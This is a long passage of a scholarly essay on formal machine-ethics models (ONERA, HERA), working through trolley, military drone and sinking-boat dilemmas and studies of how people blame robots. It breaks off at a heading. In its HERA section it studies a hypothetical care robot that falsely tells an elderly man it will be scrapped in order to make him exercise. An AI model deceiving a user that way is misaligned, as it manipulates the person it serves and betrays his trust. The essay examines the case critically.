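The order was the same in all 42 countries, each with at least 200 participants. The overall levels varied, and the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied more across countries than the gap between the switch and the loop. The sample was far from representative. Among the roughly 20,000 people who answered a further survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. This skew may help explain the high figure for the footbridge, since some earlier studies found only about 12% approved of pushing. Awad and colleagues also mention evidence that younger generations accept such sacrifices more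 readily.

Awad and colleagues think the shared order reflects basic cognitive processes more than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this explanation. The objection seems fair, because a shared order could have several causes.

The loop case is a good test of the ONERA rules because it separates using a person from pushing them. If diverting the trolley is neutral, as in the switch case, the deontological framework accepts it. Double effect rejects it only under the collateral damage rule, because the person on the loop saves the five by being hit. Nearly three quarters of participants, averaged across countries, would divert the trolley. If they count using a person as a reason against acting, most do not treat it as decisive.

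Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies, which had 24,058 participants in total. Every study compared judgements of harm as a means with judgements of harm as a side effect. Some of the cases did not involve trolleys. In one, spilled bleach is about to ruin five rare books, and people think it worse to block the bleach with somebody else's book than to divert it towards a book that is in the way.

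Across studies in which separate groups rated harm as a means and harm as a side effect on a scale, people judged harm as a means more harshly by 0.87 standard deviations. The difference was 0.99 when the harm as a means involved personal contact, such as pushing, and 0.41 when it didn't. Studies with yes-or-no answers show the same pattern. Without contact, the odds of approving were about twice as high for a side effect as for a means. Feltz and May give a ratio of 19.48 with contact, but this seems to come from a misprint, because their confidence interval implies about seven.

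The small effect without contact has been hard to reproduce. One comparison is between the loop and a version in which a boulder behind the person would stop the trolley anyway, so the death is a side effect. An early study found that 56% approved of diverting the trolley in the loop and 72% in the boulder version. Two later studies found no difference.

Feltz and May consider three explanations. People may not care about means as such, and the small remaining effect may be a kind of error. Or they may care about means but notice them mainly when there is contact, much as we need our eyes open to see that something is red. Or they may respond to the combination of means and contact, perhaps because hurting somebody on purpose with one's own hands is the typical form of violence. Feltz and May doubt that the effect is only an error, since it persists without contact and in cases where nobody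 gets hurt.

*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) reports an experiment in 45 countries, which found that personal force affected moral judgements in every cultural group. The evidence that personal force matters more when the harm is intended was clear in Western countries but inconclusive in Eastern and Southern ones.

The ONERA model has no fact for physical contact, and its collateral damage rule treats the loop and the footbridge alike. Contact can affect the model's verdicts only through the designer's labelling of pushing as "bad". A designer who chose that label by intuition may be encoding a dislike of physically pushing people, which the machine would then present to an operator as a moral principle.

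## The drone and the missile launcher: comparing lives with goods

In both trolley dilemmas, the agent compares people with people, and every outcome contains one good fact and one bad one. Bonnemains and colleagues designed a third dilemma without these simplifications. During a war, intelligence reports suggest that an automated missile launcher will attack a strategic ammunition factory, and an allied drone sets out to destroy the launcher. Before the drone gets there, a missile takes off towards a supply shed near civilians.

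The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone, and the launcher can then attack the factory. Or the drone can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory, but the missile hits the shed and harms the civilians.

### Four facts and two decisions

The authors describe the situation with four facts. They assign each fact to a field, which is a category such as humans or goods.

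| Fact | Good value | Bad value | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | safe | harmed | humans |
| Drone | undamaged | destroyed | goods |
| Goal (destroying the launcher) | reached | not reached | goods |
| Factory | undamaged | threatened | goods |

At the start, every fact has its good value except the goal, which the drone has not reached. The two decisions lead to these results:

| Decision | Event | Positive facts | Negative facts |
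|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept the missile | the missile destroys the drone | {humans safe} | {drone destroyed, goal not reached, factory threatened} |
| Pursue the goal | the drone destroys the launcher | {drone undamaged, goal reached, factory undamaged} | {humans harmed} |

Some of these choices are debatable. "Goal not reached" is true both at the start and after an interception, although an intercepted drone no longer exists and can never reach its goal. The authors suggest a third value, "compromised", and expect most of the model to work with it unchanged. They also class the factory as goods, which leaves out anybody who works there. They don't say how many civilians are near the shed or how badly the missile would hurt them.

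### Ranking humans above goods

The consequentialist framework has to compare {humans safe} with {drone undamaged, goal reached, factory undamaged}. In the switch dilemma it could count lives, but a drone, a mission and a civilian have no common unit. Bonnemains and colleagues reject a purely numerical comparison across fields, even when both sides have numbers, such as a count of people and the price of a factory.

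The first option is to leave the fields unranked. The agent then has no preference between the two sets of positive facts or between the two sets of negative facts, so both tests fail and both decisions are undetermined (?).

The second option is to rank the fields themselves. If field A ranks above field B, the agent has these preferences:

- It prefers any positive fact in A to any positive fact in B.
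- It prefers any negative fact in B to any negative fact in A.

The order reverses for negative facts because a loss in the more important field is worse. In this example, humans rank above goods, so the agent prefers safe humans to an undamaged factory, and a threatened factory to harmed humans. The same holds for the drone and the goal. Intercepting the missile therefore passes both the "better good" and "lesser evil" tests. It is acceptable (⊤), and pursuing the goal is unacceptable (⊥).

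Bonnemains and colleagues compare this method to a lexicographic preference, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A designer who uses it doesn't need an exchange rate between lives and factories, which is an advantage when nobody could defend one. It would also give an answer to Sen's Ashraf, who could not choose between saving a historic city and saving a thousand people. But it would give him the same answer if the alternative to saving the city were saving one person from a bruise. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that a fact in the higher field takes priority "whatever the magnitude of facts".

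Goods often matter because people later depend on them. An army that loses its ammunition factory, for example, may be unable to defend a town. The model includes only the state immediately after the event, so this loss counts as damage to property. A designer could add a fact about the people in the town, but then both decisions would harm humans, and the machine could not use the ranking of fields to choose between them.

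### Why double effect gives two answers

The paper labels both decisions good in this context, so the deontological framework accepts both. It gives no argument for the labels. "Pursue the goal" is also a decision to let the missile hit the shed, and a designer who described it that way might have labelled it differently.

Because of these labels, both decisions pass the first rule of double effect. Intercepting fails the collateral damage rule because the authors specify that destroying the drone leads to the humans' safety. Pursuing the goal passes it because harming the civilians does not help to destroy the launcher or protect the drone or the factory.

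That leaves proportionality. The authors assume that losing the drone, the goal or the factory's security is in each case proportional to keeping the humans safe. They also assume that harm to the humans is proportional to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. These assumptions compare single facts, while the rule compares sets. Some of the sets now have several members, so the model needs an aggregation criterion, a rule that extends a comparison of single facts to sets. The authors offer two. For a relation R and sets of facts F and G:

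Each-for-one: F R G if, for every f in F, there is some g in G such that f R g

One-for-each: F R G if, for every g in G, there is some f in F such that f R g

For the decision to pursue the goal, F is {humans harmed} and G is {drone undamaged, goal reached, factory undamaged}. Each-for-one requires the harm to be proportional to at least one good, and the decision passes because the harm is proportional to saving the factory. One-for-each requires the harm to be proportional to every good, and the decision fails because the harm is not proportional to saving the drone.

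For intercepting, each of the three losses is proportional to the only good, so both criteria are satisfied. This doesn't help, because the decision has already failed the collateral damage rule. The full set of verdicts is:

| Framework | Intercept the missile | Pursue the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, fields unranked | ? | ? |
| Consequentialist, humans above goods | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| Deontological | ⊤ | ⊤ |
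| Double effect, each-for-one | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| Double effect, one-for-each | ⊥ | ⊥ |

Bonnemains and colleagues mention voting as one possible way to combine frameworks. Suppose a machine counted approvals, using the consequentialist framework with ranked fields. With one-for-each, intercepting would win by two approvals to one. With each-for-one, the decisions would tie at two each. Whether saving the civilians gets a majority therefore depends on a technical choice that an operator would probably never hear about.

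Under one-for-each, an extra benefit oddly counts against the decision in this case. Pursuing the goal would pass the proportionality rule if the factory were the only good on the list, but it fails because it also keeps the drone intact. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides up the facts. If the designer replaced the three goods with a single fact, "mission successful", the two criteria would always agree.

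Each-for-one has a different weakness. It compares each harm with a good separately and never adds the harms up, so one important good can justify any number of smaller harms.

Bonnemains and colleagues introduced both criteria in 2016, under the names "democratic" and "elitist", with a story about a boy called Sam who wants a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty, which he considers proportional to having a candy. He will also get punished, which he does not. Theft fails each-for-one because of the punishment but passes one-for-each because of the guilt. Killing the seller fails both, since neither going to jail nor never having candy again is proportional to a candy. (The seller's death is not on the list, perhaps because the list contains only what is bad for Sam.)

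In this story, adding a harm could make the murder proportionate, an awkward consequence that the paper doesn't mention. If Sam also felt guilty about the killing, and still considered guilt proportional to a candy, the murder would pass one-for-each.

### The same sets in opposite order

The consequentialist framework also needs an aggregation criterion to compare sets with several members. In the drone dilemma, both criteria gave the same result because, under the ranking of fields, the agent preferred safe humans to all three goods.

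To show that these can give different results, Bonnemains and colleagues return to the footbridge case and add a fact, whether the agent becomes a murderer. Pushing the man has the positive fact {five alive}, and doing nothing has {not a murderer, man alive}. They assume the agent ranks not being a murderer above the five being alive, and the five being alive above the man being alive.

Each-for-one prefers {five alive}, because five people alive is better than one man alive, and the rule only requires it to be better than one member of the other set. One-for-each prefers {not a murderer, man alive}, because not being a murderer is better than five people alive, which is the only member of the other set.

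When an agent can rank all the facts, each-for-one compares the least preferred fact in each set, which here are "five alive" and "man alive". One-for-each compares the most preferred, which are "five alive" and "not a murderer".

The authors stop at the positive facts, but the definitions also determine the verdicts once we know the agent's preferences among harms. Suppose these mirror its preferences among goods, so that it would rather see one person dead than five, and five dead than become a murderer. The negative facts are {man dead, murderer} for pushing and {five dead} for doing nothing. A designer could choose a separate criterion for each test, which gives four combinations:

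| Criterion for goods | Criterion for harms | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each-for-one | each-for-one | ? | ? |
| One-for-each | one-for-each | ? | ? |
| Each-for-one | one-for-each | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| One-for-each | each-for-one | ⊥ | ⊤ |

The agent's preferences are the same in every row. When both tests use the same criterion, one favours pushing and the other favours doing nothing, so the framework gives no verdict. When the tests use different criteria, the framework gives a firm verdict, but swapping the criteria reverses that verdict.

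The extra fact is also odd for a consequentialist to use, because "not a murderer" is a judgement of the act but is presented as a consequence.

### When there is no good or no harm

The definitions create a further problem, which Bonnemains and colleagues do not raise. They allow facts that are neither positive nor negative, so an outcome may contain no positive facts or no negative ones. The criteria then have to compare an empty set with another set.

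In logic, a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. For example, if there are no dragons in a room, the statement "every dragon in the room is asleep" is true. Each-for-one sets a condition for every member of F, so an empty F always meets it and counts as preferable to any other set. One-for-each sets a condition for every member of G, so any set counts as preferable to an empty G.

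| Criterion | Comparing goods | Comparing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Each-for-one | no good done beats some good done (wrong) | no harm beats some harm (right) |
| One-for-each | some good done beats no good done (right) | some harm beats no harm (wrong) |

Neither criterion works for both tests, and each can give absurd verdicts. Suppose a robot can bring a patient a glass of water or stay put, and neither choice harms anyone. If staying put counts as "no gain", its set of positive facts is empty. With each-for-one, staying put passes both tests, so it is acceptable and bringing the water is unacceptable. Now suppose the robot can break a vase or stand still, and neither choice does any good. If an unbroken vase counts as "no loss", one-for-each makes breaking the vase acceptable and standing still unacceptable.

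Similar mistakes occur when no set is empty. Each-for-one ranks {five alive} above {five alive, man alive}, because five people alive is better than one man alive. Under this rule, saving an additional person makes the outcome worse. One-for-each ranks {five dead, man dead} above {five dead}, because one death is better than five, so an additional death makes the outcome better.

Designers can combine criteria in this framework, and one option, based on the table, is to use one-for-each for goods and each-for-one for harms. An agent that can rank all the facts then compares outcomes by their best goods and by their worst harms. This avoids the errors above, but it still gives no weight to an additional survivor when the same five people survive either way, because the best goods are equal. A designer could fix this by removing the facts that both outcomes share before comparing the rest.

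A special rule for empty sets would still be necessary. Bonnemains and colleagues warn that preferences between sets may not keep the properties of a strict order. Both criteria do keep them for finite, non-empty sets. For example, two such sets cannot each be preferable to the other, because that would require an endless chain of facts, each less preferred than the one before, and the sets are finite. But both criteria make the empty set preferable to itself. If two decisions do neither good nor harm, each is better than the other, so each is both acceptable and unacceptable.

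*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) handles a related problem by giving empty sets their own rules. It uses two similar criteria to compare the sets of premises or rules of thumb on which arguments depend. Under both, an empty set is never weaker than another set, and any set with members is weaker than an empty one. This makes sense for arguments, since one that depends on no uncertain premises has no weak point of that kind. The same approach would suit harms, where having none is best, but goods would need the opposite.

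For proportionality, each-for-one handles empty sets correctly by itself. A decision that does no harm always passes, and one that does harm without any good always fails. One-for-each wrongly accepts harm that brings no good and rejects a good deed that does no harm. This seems a strong reason to prefer each-for-one, even though it doesn't add harms up. But with each-for-one, double effect permits the drone to let the missile through.

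### Can harming people be proportional to saving a factory?

The permission depends on the assumption that harm to the humans is proportional to saving the factory. In the same example, every fact about humans ranks above every fact about goods. These two assumptions seem to conflict, since it is hard to see how harm to humans could be no more important than saving a factory if facts about humans always rank higher.

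The formulas are consistent. The preference relation compares goods with goods and harms with harms, proportionality compares harms with goods, and no axiom in the model links the two. Keeping them separate is also defensible. A consequentialist looks for the best option, while the proportionality rule only excludes harm that is excessive relative to the good achieved. An officer might believe saving the civilians would be better and still believe letting the missile through would not be disproportionate.

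This is a reasonable defence of a moderate preference for people over goods, but it is much less convincing for a preference that holds at any magnitude. If the civilians would only get cuts and bruises, the proportionality assumption is plausible, but few people would give up a vital factory to protect them. Putting people first is plausible if dozens of civilians would die, but then the proportionality assumption needs a strong argument. Perhaps both assumptions are reasonable at some level of harm in between, but the model cannot represent that level because "humans harmed" does not distinguish degrees of harm.

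A program could at least search for such cases by listing every harm that is proportional to a good even though the agent would rather lose the good than cause the harm. The list would include harming the civilians to save the factory, but not killing the man on the footbridge to save five people. A designer should be able to explain each entry, though an entry is not necessarily a mistake.

Bonnemains and colleagues accept that nobody can define proportionality once and for all, because it depends on an assessment of the situation. ETHICAA's white paper goes further, describing both proportionality and the task of telling civilians from soldiers as very hard to translate into an algorithm for military robots, especially when fighters wear no uniform and one side has far better technology. In the drone dilemma the designer has already supplied both judgements, so success would be little evidence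 of how the model would perform on a real battlefield.

### Why the drone may not sacrifice itself

The doctrine of double effect rules out intercepting the missile under either criterion. Bonnemains and colleagues were uneasy about this in both papers, saying that the doctrine forbids self-sacrifice and asking whether we shouldn't expect it of an agent when a human life is in danger. It seems clear that we should expect it of a drone.

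The collateral damage rule, which produces this verdict, does not mention the agent. It applies to any negative fact, so it would also forbid the drone to steer a second, empty drone into the missile's path. Read literally, the rule would even forbid Sam to buy his candy, because the 2016 paper lists having no more money as a negative fact of the purchase, and he gets the candy by parting with the money. The paper uses the story only to illustrate proportionality, and the purchase passes that test.

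The traditional doctrine is much narrower. It concerns morally grave harms, such as causing someone's death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Losing equipment is not normally such a harm. Aristotle discussed a similar case, in which sailors throw their cargo overboard in a storm. In a passage that appears in Health Care Ethics USA, he observes that nobody voluntarily throws goods away in the abstract, but any sensible man does so to save himself and his crew. The ONERA model would forbid this because losing the cargo is the means of saving the ship.

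One could also dispute that the drone's destruction is a means of saving the civilians. The drone only needs to block the missile, and if it survived the impact, the civilians would be just as safe. This is the problem of closeness again, and it is no easier to solve here than in the case of the man on the bridge.

A quick fix would be to stop counting "drone destroyed" as a negative fact. Intercepting would then pass all three rules. But the agent would also ignore the loss of a drone in every other decision, and might destroy itself to save something trivial.

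A better solution would be to restrict the collateral damage rule to negative facts in the human field and leave the proportionality rule as it is. The drone could then sacrifice itself for the civilians, because its destruction is proportional to their safety, but not for something less important than a drone. Pushing the man off the footbridge would still be unacceptable. It would also be unacceptable for a person to die shielding others from the missile, because that death is a negative fact in the human field. To permit it, a model would have to distinguish giving up one's own life from taking somebody else's.

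## The sinking boat and the lying care robot: causal models with a "not applicable" verdict

In the ONERA model, the designer has to state which facts bring about which others. HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library for robots, derives these links from a description of how the situation works. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented it in 2017 in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. A robot using HERA can apply several ethical principles to the same situation. If the principles all permit a plan, more people may find it acceptable, and if they disagree, the robot can pause and ask somebody.

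### Actions, equations and causes

HERA describes a situation with variables that are either true or false. Some stand for actions, and the agent always takes exactly one of these. The rest stand for consequences, and each consequence has an equation that fixes its value. For the trolley at the switch, the equations are:

one dies := switch

five die := ¬switch

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the five die unless the agent moves the switch. The equations may not be circular, so a program can start from the chosen action and compute every consequence in turn. The designer also lists what the agent intends by each action and assigns each action and consequence a whole-number utility. Here the single death has a utility of −1 and the five deaths −5, while the corresponding survivals have utilities of +1 and +5. All of this together is called a causal agency model.

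A but-for cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. Suppose the agent takes option w in model M. Then y is a but-for cause of φ if two conditions hold:

M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ

M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

The first line means that y and φ are both true. The second means that φ becomes false if we force y to be false, overriding y's equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the switch case, the worker's death is not a but-for cause of the five surviving, because the five still live if we force "one dies" to be false while the switch stays moved.

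The designer still has to write the equations, which brings back the problem of closeness. For the footbridge case, the designer could write "five die := ¬push" or "five die := ¬man dies". Both predict the right outcome for each option, but only the second makes the man's death a means.

### Three principles

HERA's utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Moving the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle permits only moving the switch. If the options tie, it permits both, whereas the ONERA framework leaves both undetermined.

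The Pareto principle permits any option that no alternative dominates. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones and is better in at least one respect. The size of a benefit or harm makes no difference. At the switch, somebody dies under each option who would live under the other, so neither dominates and the principle permits both.

HERA's principle of double effect looks at an action's direct consequences, meaning those of which the action is a but-for cause. It has five conditions:

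- Act: the action itself has a utility of at least zero.
- No bad aim: the agent intends no consequence with negative utility.
- Good aim: the agent intends at least one consequence with positive utility.
- Means: no bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
- Proportion: the utilities of the direct consequences add up to more than zero.

Because the model includes intentions, it can classify moving the switch out of hatred for the worker as unacceptable, which the ONERA model cannot do. But the proportion condition is lenient enough to allow killing four people as a side effect of saving five.

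The verdicts also depend on counting survival as a benefit. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, mention that survival could be given a utility of zero, since the people were alive to begin with. They say this would not change their findings, which is true for the utilitarian and Pareto principles they use. But under double effect, moving the switch would then be forbidden, because it would have no good consequence to aim at and a total utility of −1.

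### Throwing a man off a boat

An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people in it. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, he will die and the other three will live. Otherwise all four will drown. Lindner and colleagues use three equations, in which ∨ means "or":

boat sinks := ¬throw

biggest person dies := throw ∨ boat sinks

other three die := boat sinks

| Option | Biggest person | Other three | Total utility |
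|---|---|---|---|
| Throw him overboard | dies (−1) | live (+3) | 2 |
| Refrain | dies (−1) | die (−3) | −4 |

The utilitarian principle permits only throwing him overboard. So does the Pareto principle, because refraining saves nobody whom throwing would kill.

To apply the principle of double effect, the program checks whether throwing him is a but-for cause of his death. If we set "throw" to false, the boat sinks and he drowns anyway. The throw is therefore not a but-for cause, so his death is not one of its direct consequences, and the principle permits the throw.

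### A lie for Mr Smith's health

A care robot is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat well, but he won't. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. He believes this, starts exercising and becomes healthy:

false belief := lie

motivation := false belief

exercise := motivation

health := exercise

The utilities are −1 for the false belief, +5 for health and −5 for ill health. Lying therefore scores 4 and refraining scores −5, so the utilitarian principle permits only lying. The Pareto principle permits both options, because lying adds a bad consequence and refraining loses a good one.

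Double effect forbids the lie. If we set "false belief" to false, Mr Smith has no motivation, doesn't exercise and doesn't become healthy. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health, so the lie fails the means condition. A designer who thinks lying is wrong in itself can assign the −1 to the lie instead of the belief. The lie is then still forbidden, but because it fails the act condition.

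Raising the value of health from 5 to 5,000 would not make the lie permissible, because the means condition does not depend on amounts. So a robot that follows this principle may divert a trolley onto a worker but may not tell an old man a small lie for his own good. Like the ONERA model, HERA applies the restriction to any harm, however small.

### Why refraining is "not applicable"

These are the verdicts for the three dilemmas, according to the table that Lindner and colleagues give:

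| Dilemma and option | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: move the switch | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Trolley: refrain | forbidden | permitted | not applicable |
| Boat: throw him overboard | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Boat: refrain | forbidden | forbidden | not applicable |
| Care robot: lie | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Care robot: refrain | forbidden | permitted | not applicable |

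Refraining has its own action variable, but it appears in no equation. The five die because "switch" is false, not because "refrain" is true. Refraining is therefore never a but-for cause, so it has no direct consequences to which the conditions of double effect could apply. Lindner and colleagues conclude that applying the principle to refraining makes no sense.

The paper is inconsistent about this. It also says that double effect permits refraining from the lie and from moving the switch, yet its formula forbids refraining. The formula requires a good aim and a total above zero, and an action without direct consequences has neither. A programmer has to add "not applicable" as a special case, or the robot will reject both the lie and the refusal to lie.

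"Not applicable" differs from the ONERA model's "undetermined". A better ranking of the facts might settle an undetermined decision, but when a principle is not applicable, no further information would help, and the operator should consult another principle. A machine that combines principles by voting should leave the inapplicable ones out of the count.

The "not applicable" verdict avoids the ONERA model's rejection of both options in the footbridge dilemma, but it also applies to an agent that lets a child drown to keep its own clothes dry. The utilitarian principle forbids that choice, but a robot that used only double effect would not rule it out.

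The verdict also depends on how the designer writes the equations. "Five die := refrain" gives the same outcomes as "five die := ¬switch", because the agent always does one or the other. But under the first equation, refraining is a but-for cause of five deaths, so the principle of double effect forbids refraining. Lindner and colleagues chose the second form so that refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it.

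### When a harm has two sufficient causes

Most people would say that a crew who threw a man into the sea had killed him, even if he would have drowned anyway. The but-for test gives the wrong answer here because the sinking alone would have been sufficient to cause his death.

The test also fails when both causes operate at once. Suppose a robot runs a factory and can save its owner money (+1) by dumping waste in a river. Another factory is already dumping enough to kill ten people downstream (−10), and the robot's waste would also be enough to kill them. If we set the robot's dumping to false in the model, the ten still die, so their deaths are not a direct consequence of it. The robot aims only at the saving, so double effect permits the dumping. The same reasoning permits the other factory's dumping, so the test identifies neither factory as a cause of the ten deaths.

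Joseph Halpern's work inspired the definition that Lindner and colleagues use. They acknowledge that Halpern has definitions that go beyond but-for causes and can count several things together as one cause, but they say their examples don't need these. In one version, from Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016), we can hold other facts at their actual values while we remove the suspected cause. In the boat case, if we hold fixed that the boat stayed afloat and remove the throw, the man lives, so the throw caused his death. In the river case, the two factories' dumping together is the cause, and each factory's dumping is part of it.

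If being part of a cause is enough, the ten deaths count against the robot, its total falls to −9, and double effect forbids the dumping, which seems right.

The boat verdict would not change. His death would now count as a direct consequence, but the total would still be 3 − 1 = 2. His death would also not be a means, because the equations make the others' survival depend on the boat staying afloat, not on his death. So the permission doesn't depend on the claim that the crew didn't kill him.

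The definition of causation would matter in a boat with only two people. Under the but-for test, throwing one overboard totals +1 and is permissible. Under Halpern's definition, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, and the principle of double effect forbids it, although both people will drown if the crew does nothing. The fact that the person thrown overboard would have died anyway seems relevant to how much harm the crew does, but not to whether they killed him. HERA uses the same test for both questions. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) presents a logic program for actual causation in machine ethics.

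### Cake or death

In these cases the robot knows what is good and bad, but Lindner and colleagues also consider one that doesn't, using a deliberately silly example from Stuart Armstrong. The robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, and is unsure which is good. It starts with four causal agency models, which it considers equally likely, then sees somebody praise a cake and somebody sanction a death.

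| Model | Utility of cake | Utility of three deaths | Belief at the start | After the praise | After the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| M2 | +1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| M3 | −1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| M4 | +1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It assumes that the likelihood of praise is 0.8 if the thing praised is good and 0.2 if it isn't, and the reverse for a sanction. It multiplies its belief in each model by the likelihood of what it saw, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For M2, the praise gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The four products add up to 0.5, so the new belief in M2 is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

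The robot's belief that an action is permissible under a principle is the sum of its beliefs in the models where the principle permits that action:

| Principle and action | At the start | After the praise | After the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect: bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
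| Pareto: bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The praise does not change the utilitarian figures. Three deaths always outweigh one cake, so a utilitarian only needs to know whether deaths are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also learn less from such praise.

Under the Pareto principle, the probability that killing is permissible stays higher because of M1, where cakes and deaths are both bad. They are bad in different ways, so neither option dominates, and the principle permits killing three people instead of baking an unwelcome cake. Even if the robot became certain that deaths are bad, it would still give killing a 0.20 probability of being permissible, equal to the probability it still assigns to cakes being bad.

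Lindner and colleagues set no threshold for turning these figures into decisions, and a 0.20 chance that an action is permissible should matter more when the action is killing than when it is baking. The robot also learns only from approval and disapproval, so it would become just as confident that killing was good if the people around it praised killing.

The robot can revise its beliefs about values in this way but not its beliefs about causes. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises this as an important concern, because a person has to build the causal models in advance and the agent cannot change them in a new environment. Lindner and colleagues admit the limitation. Lindner and Bentzen have since added a Kantian principle to the library, in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*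 (2024) describes a re-implementation used for a smart home.

### How people judge the dilemmas and the robots

Kuhnert and colleagues used HERA to predict which dilemmas people find hard. The utilitarian and Pareto principles permit the same option in the boat case, but disagree in the switch case and in one where doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. They therefore predicted that people would find the boat case easier than the other two.

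Kuhnert and colleagues asked 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which dilemma in each pair was harder to decide if the aim was to save lives. People split evenly between the trolley and the pregnancy, but 44 found the trolley harder than the boat, and 38 found the pregnancy harder than the boat. The researchers report both differences as significant, but an exact two-sided test on 38 out of 60 gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People also rated the difficulty of the dilemma they had picked, and these ratings did not differ significantly. The boat was the only dilemma of its type in the comparison, so it may have seemed easier for a reason unrelated to its type.

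The group also built IMMANUEL, a 3D-printed robot head that can talk about moral dilemmas. *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017) describes conversations in which the robot and a person discussed whether a lie was permissible. The robot first seemed unsure, then disagreed with whatever the person thought and asked for reasons. People with utilitarian leanings were more certain at first than those with deontological leanings, but the difference was gone by the end. Both groups included people who defended the lie and people who opposed it.

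In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018), the robot IMMANUEL told 30 students about four dilemmas that its "colleagues" had faced, including the one about Mr Smith's robot. An experimenter secretly operated IMMANUEL. The students said what each colleague should do, heard what it had done, and rated its blame on an 11-point scale from 0 to 100.

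| Dilemma | Utilitarian choice | Students in favour | Median blame for it | Median blame for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | lie to Mr Smith | 16 of 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Childcare | allow a film the parent has forbidden | 2 of 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Shopping | donate excess change to an orphanage | 3 of 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Runaway mine train | sacrifice one miner to save four | 24 of 30 | 30 | 50 |

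The differences in blame were significant for childcare and shopping but not for the train. For the lie, the difference lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Wächter and Lindner conclude that a utilitarian calculus suits companion robots poorly. That conclusion depends partly on what they count as utilitarian. They admit that a utilitarian might be indifferent about the change, and one who considered the parent's trust could easily object to the film.

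Trust is also missing from HERA's model of the lie. The students' most common argument, made nine times, was that the lie was useful, but five times somebody objected that it would betray Mr Smith's trust. A designer could add betrayed trust as a consequence, but with the other utilities unchanged, it would need a utility below −9 for the utilitarian principle to forbid the lie.

Lindner and colleagues want a robot to signal uncertainty when its principles disagree, but people may blame the robot more if it does. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video in which IMMANUEL says it would push the man off the footbridge. In one version it sounds sure, and in the other it hesitates, looks around and says "hm". Over the whole sample, the difference in blame narrowly missed significance. Among the 53 people who had never heard of trolley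 problems, median blame was 5 out of 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one. This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked at this subgroup only after the main test found no significant difference.

HERA gives the same verdict whether a person or a robot is acting, but people may judge the two differently. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgements of humans and robots in the same dilemma, using two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed robots more than humans for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, but blamed humans more for making it than for doing nothing.

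People don't always prefer utilitarian robots. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. If they are right, HERA doesn't need information about who is acting, but if Malle and colleagues are right, the same model should sometimes give a robot and its owner different verdicts.

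## Self-sacrifice: double effect with beliefs and intentions

A designer who uses HERA has to write down what the agent intends by each action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a richer logic in which a program can derive an agent's intentions from what it knows and believes. They call it the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is a standard set of axioms about how events change the world over time, and it adds operators for mental states and duties:

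- K(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ.
- B(a, t, φ): agent a believes at time t that φ.
- I(a, t, φ): agent a intends at time t that φ.
- O(a, t, σ, φ): in situation σ, agent a ought at time t to make φ true.

These operators need their own rules. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. Ordinary first-order logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, so it would follow that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if she doesn't know whose knife it is. The calculus blocks this replacement inside K, B and I.

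### The clauses

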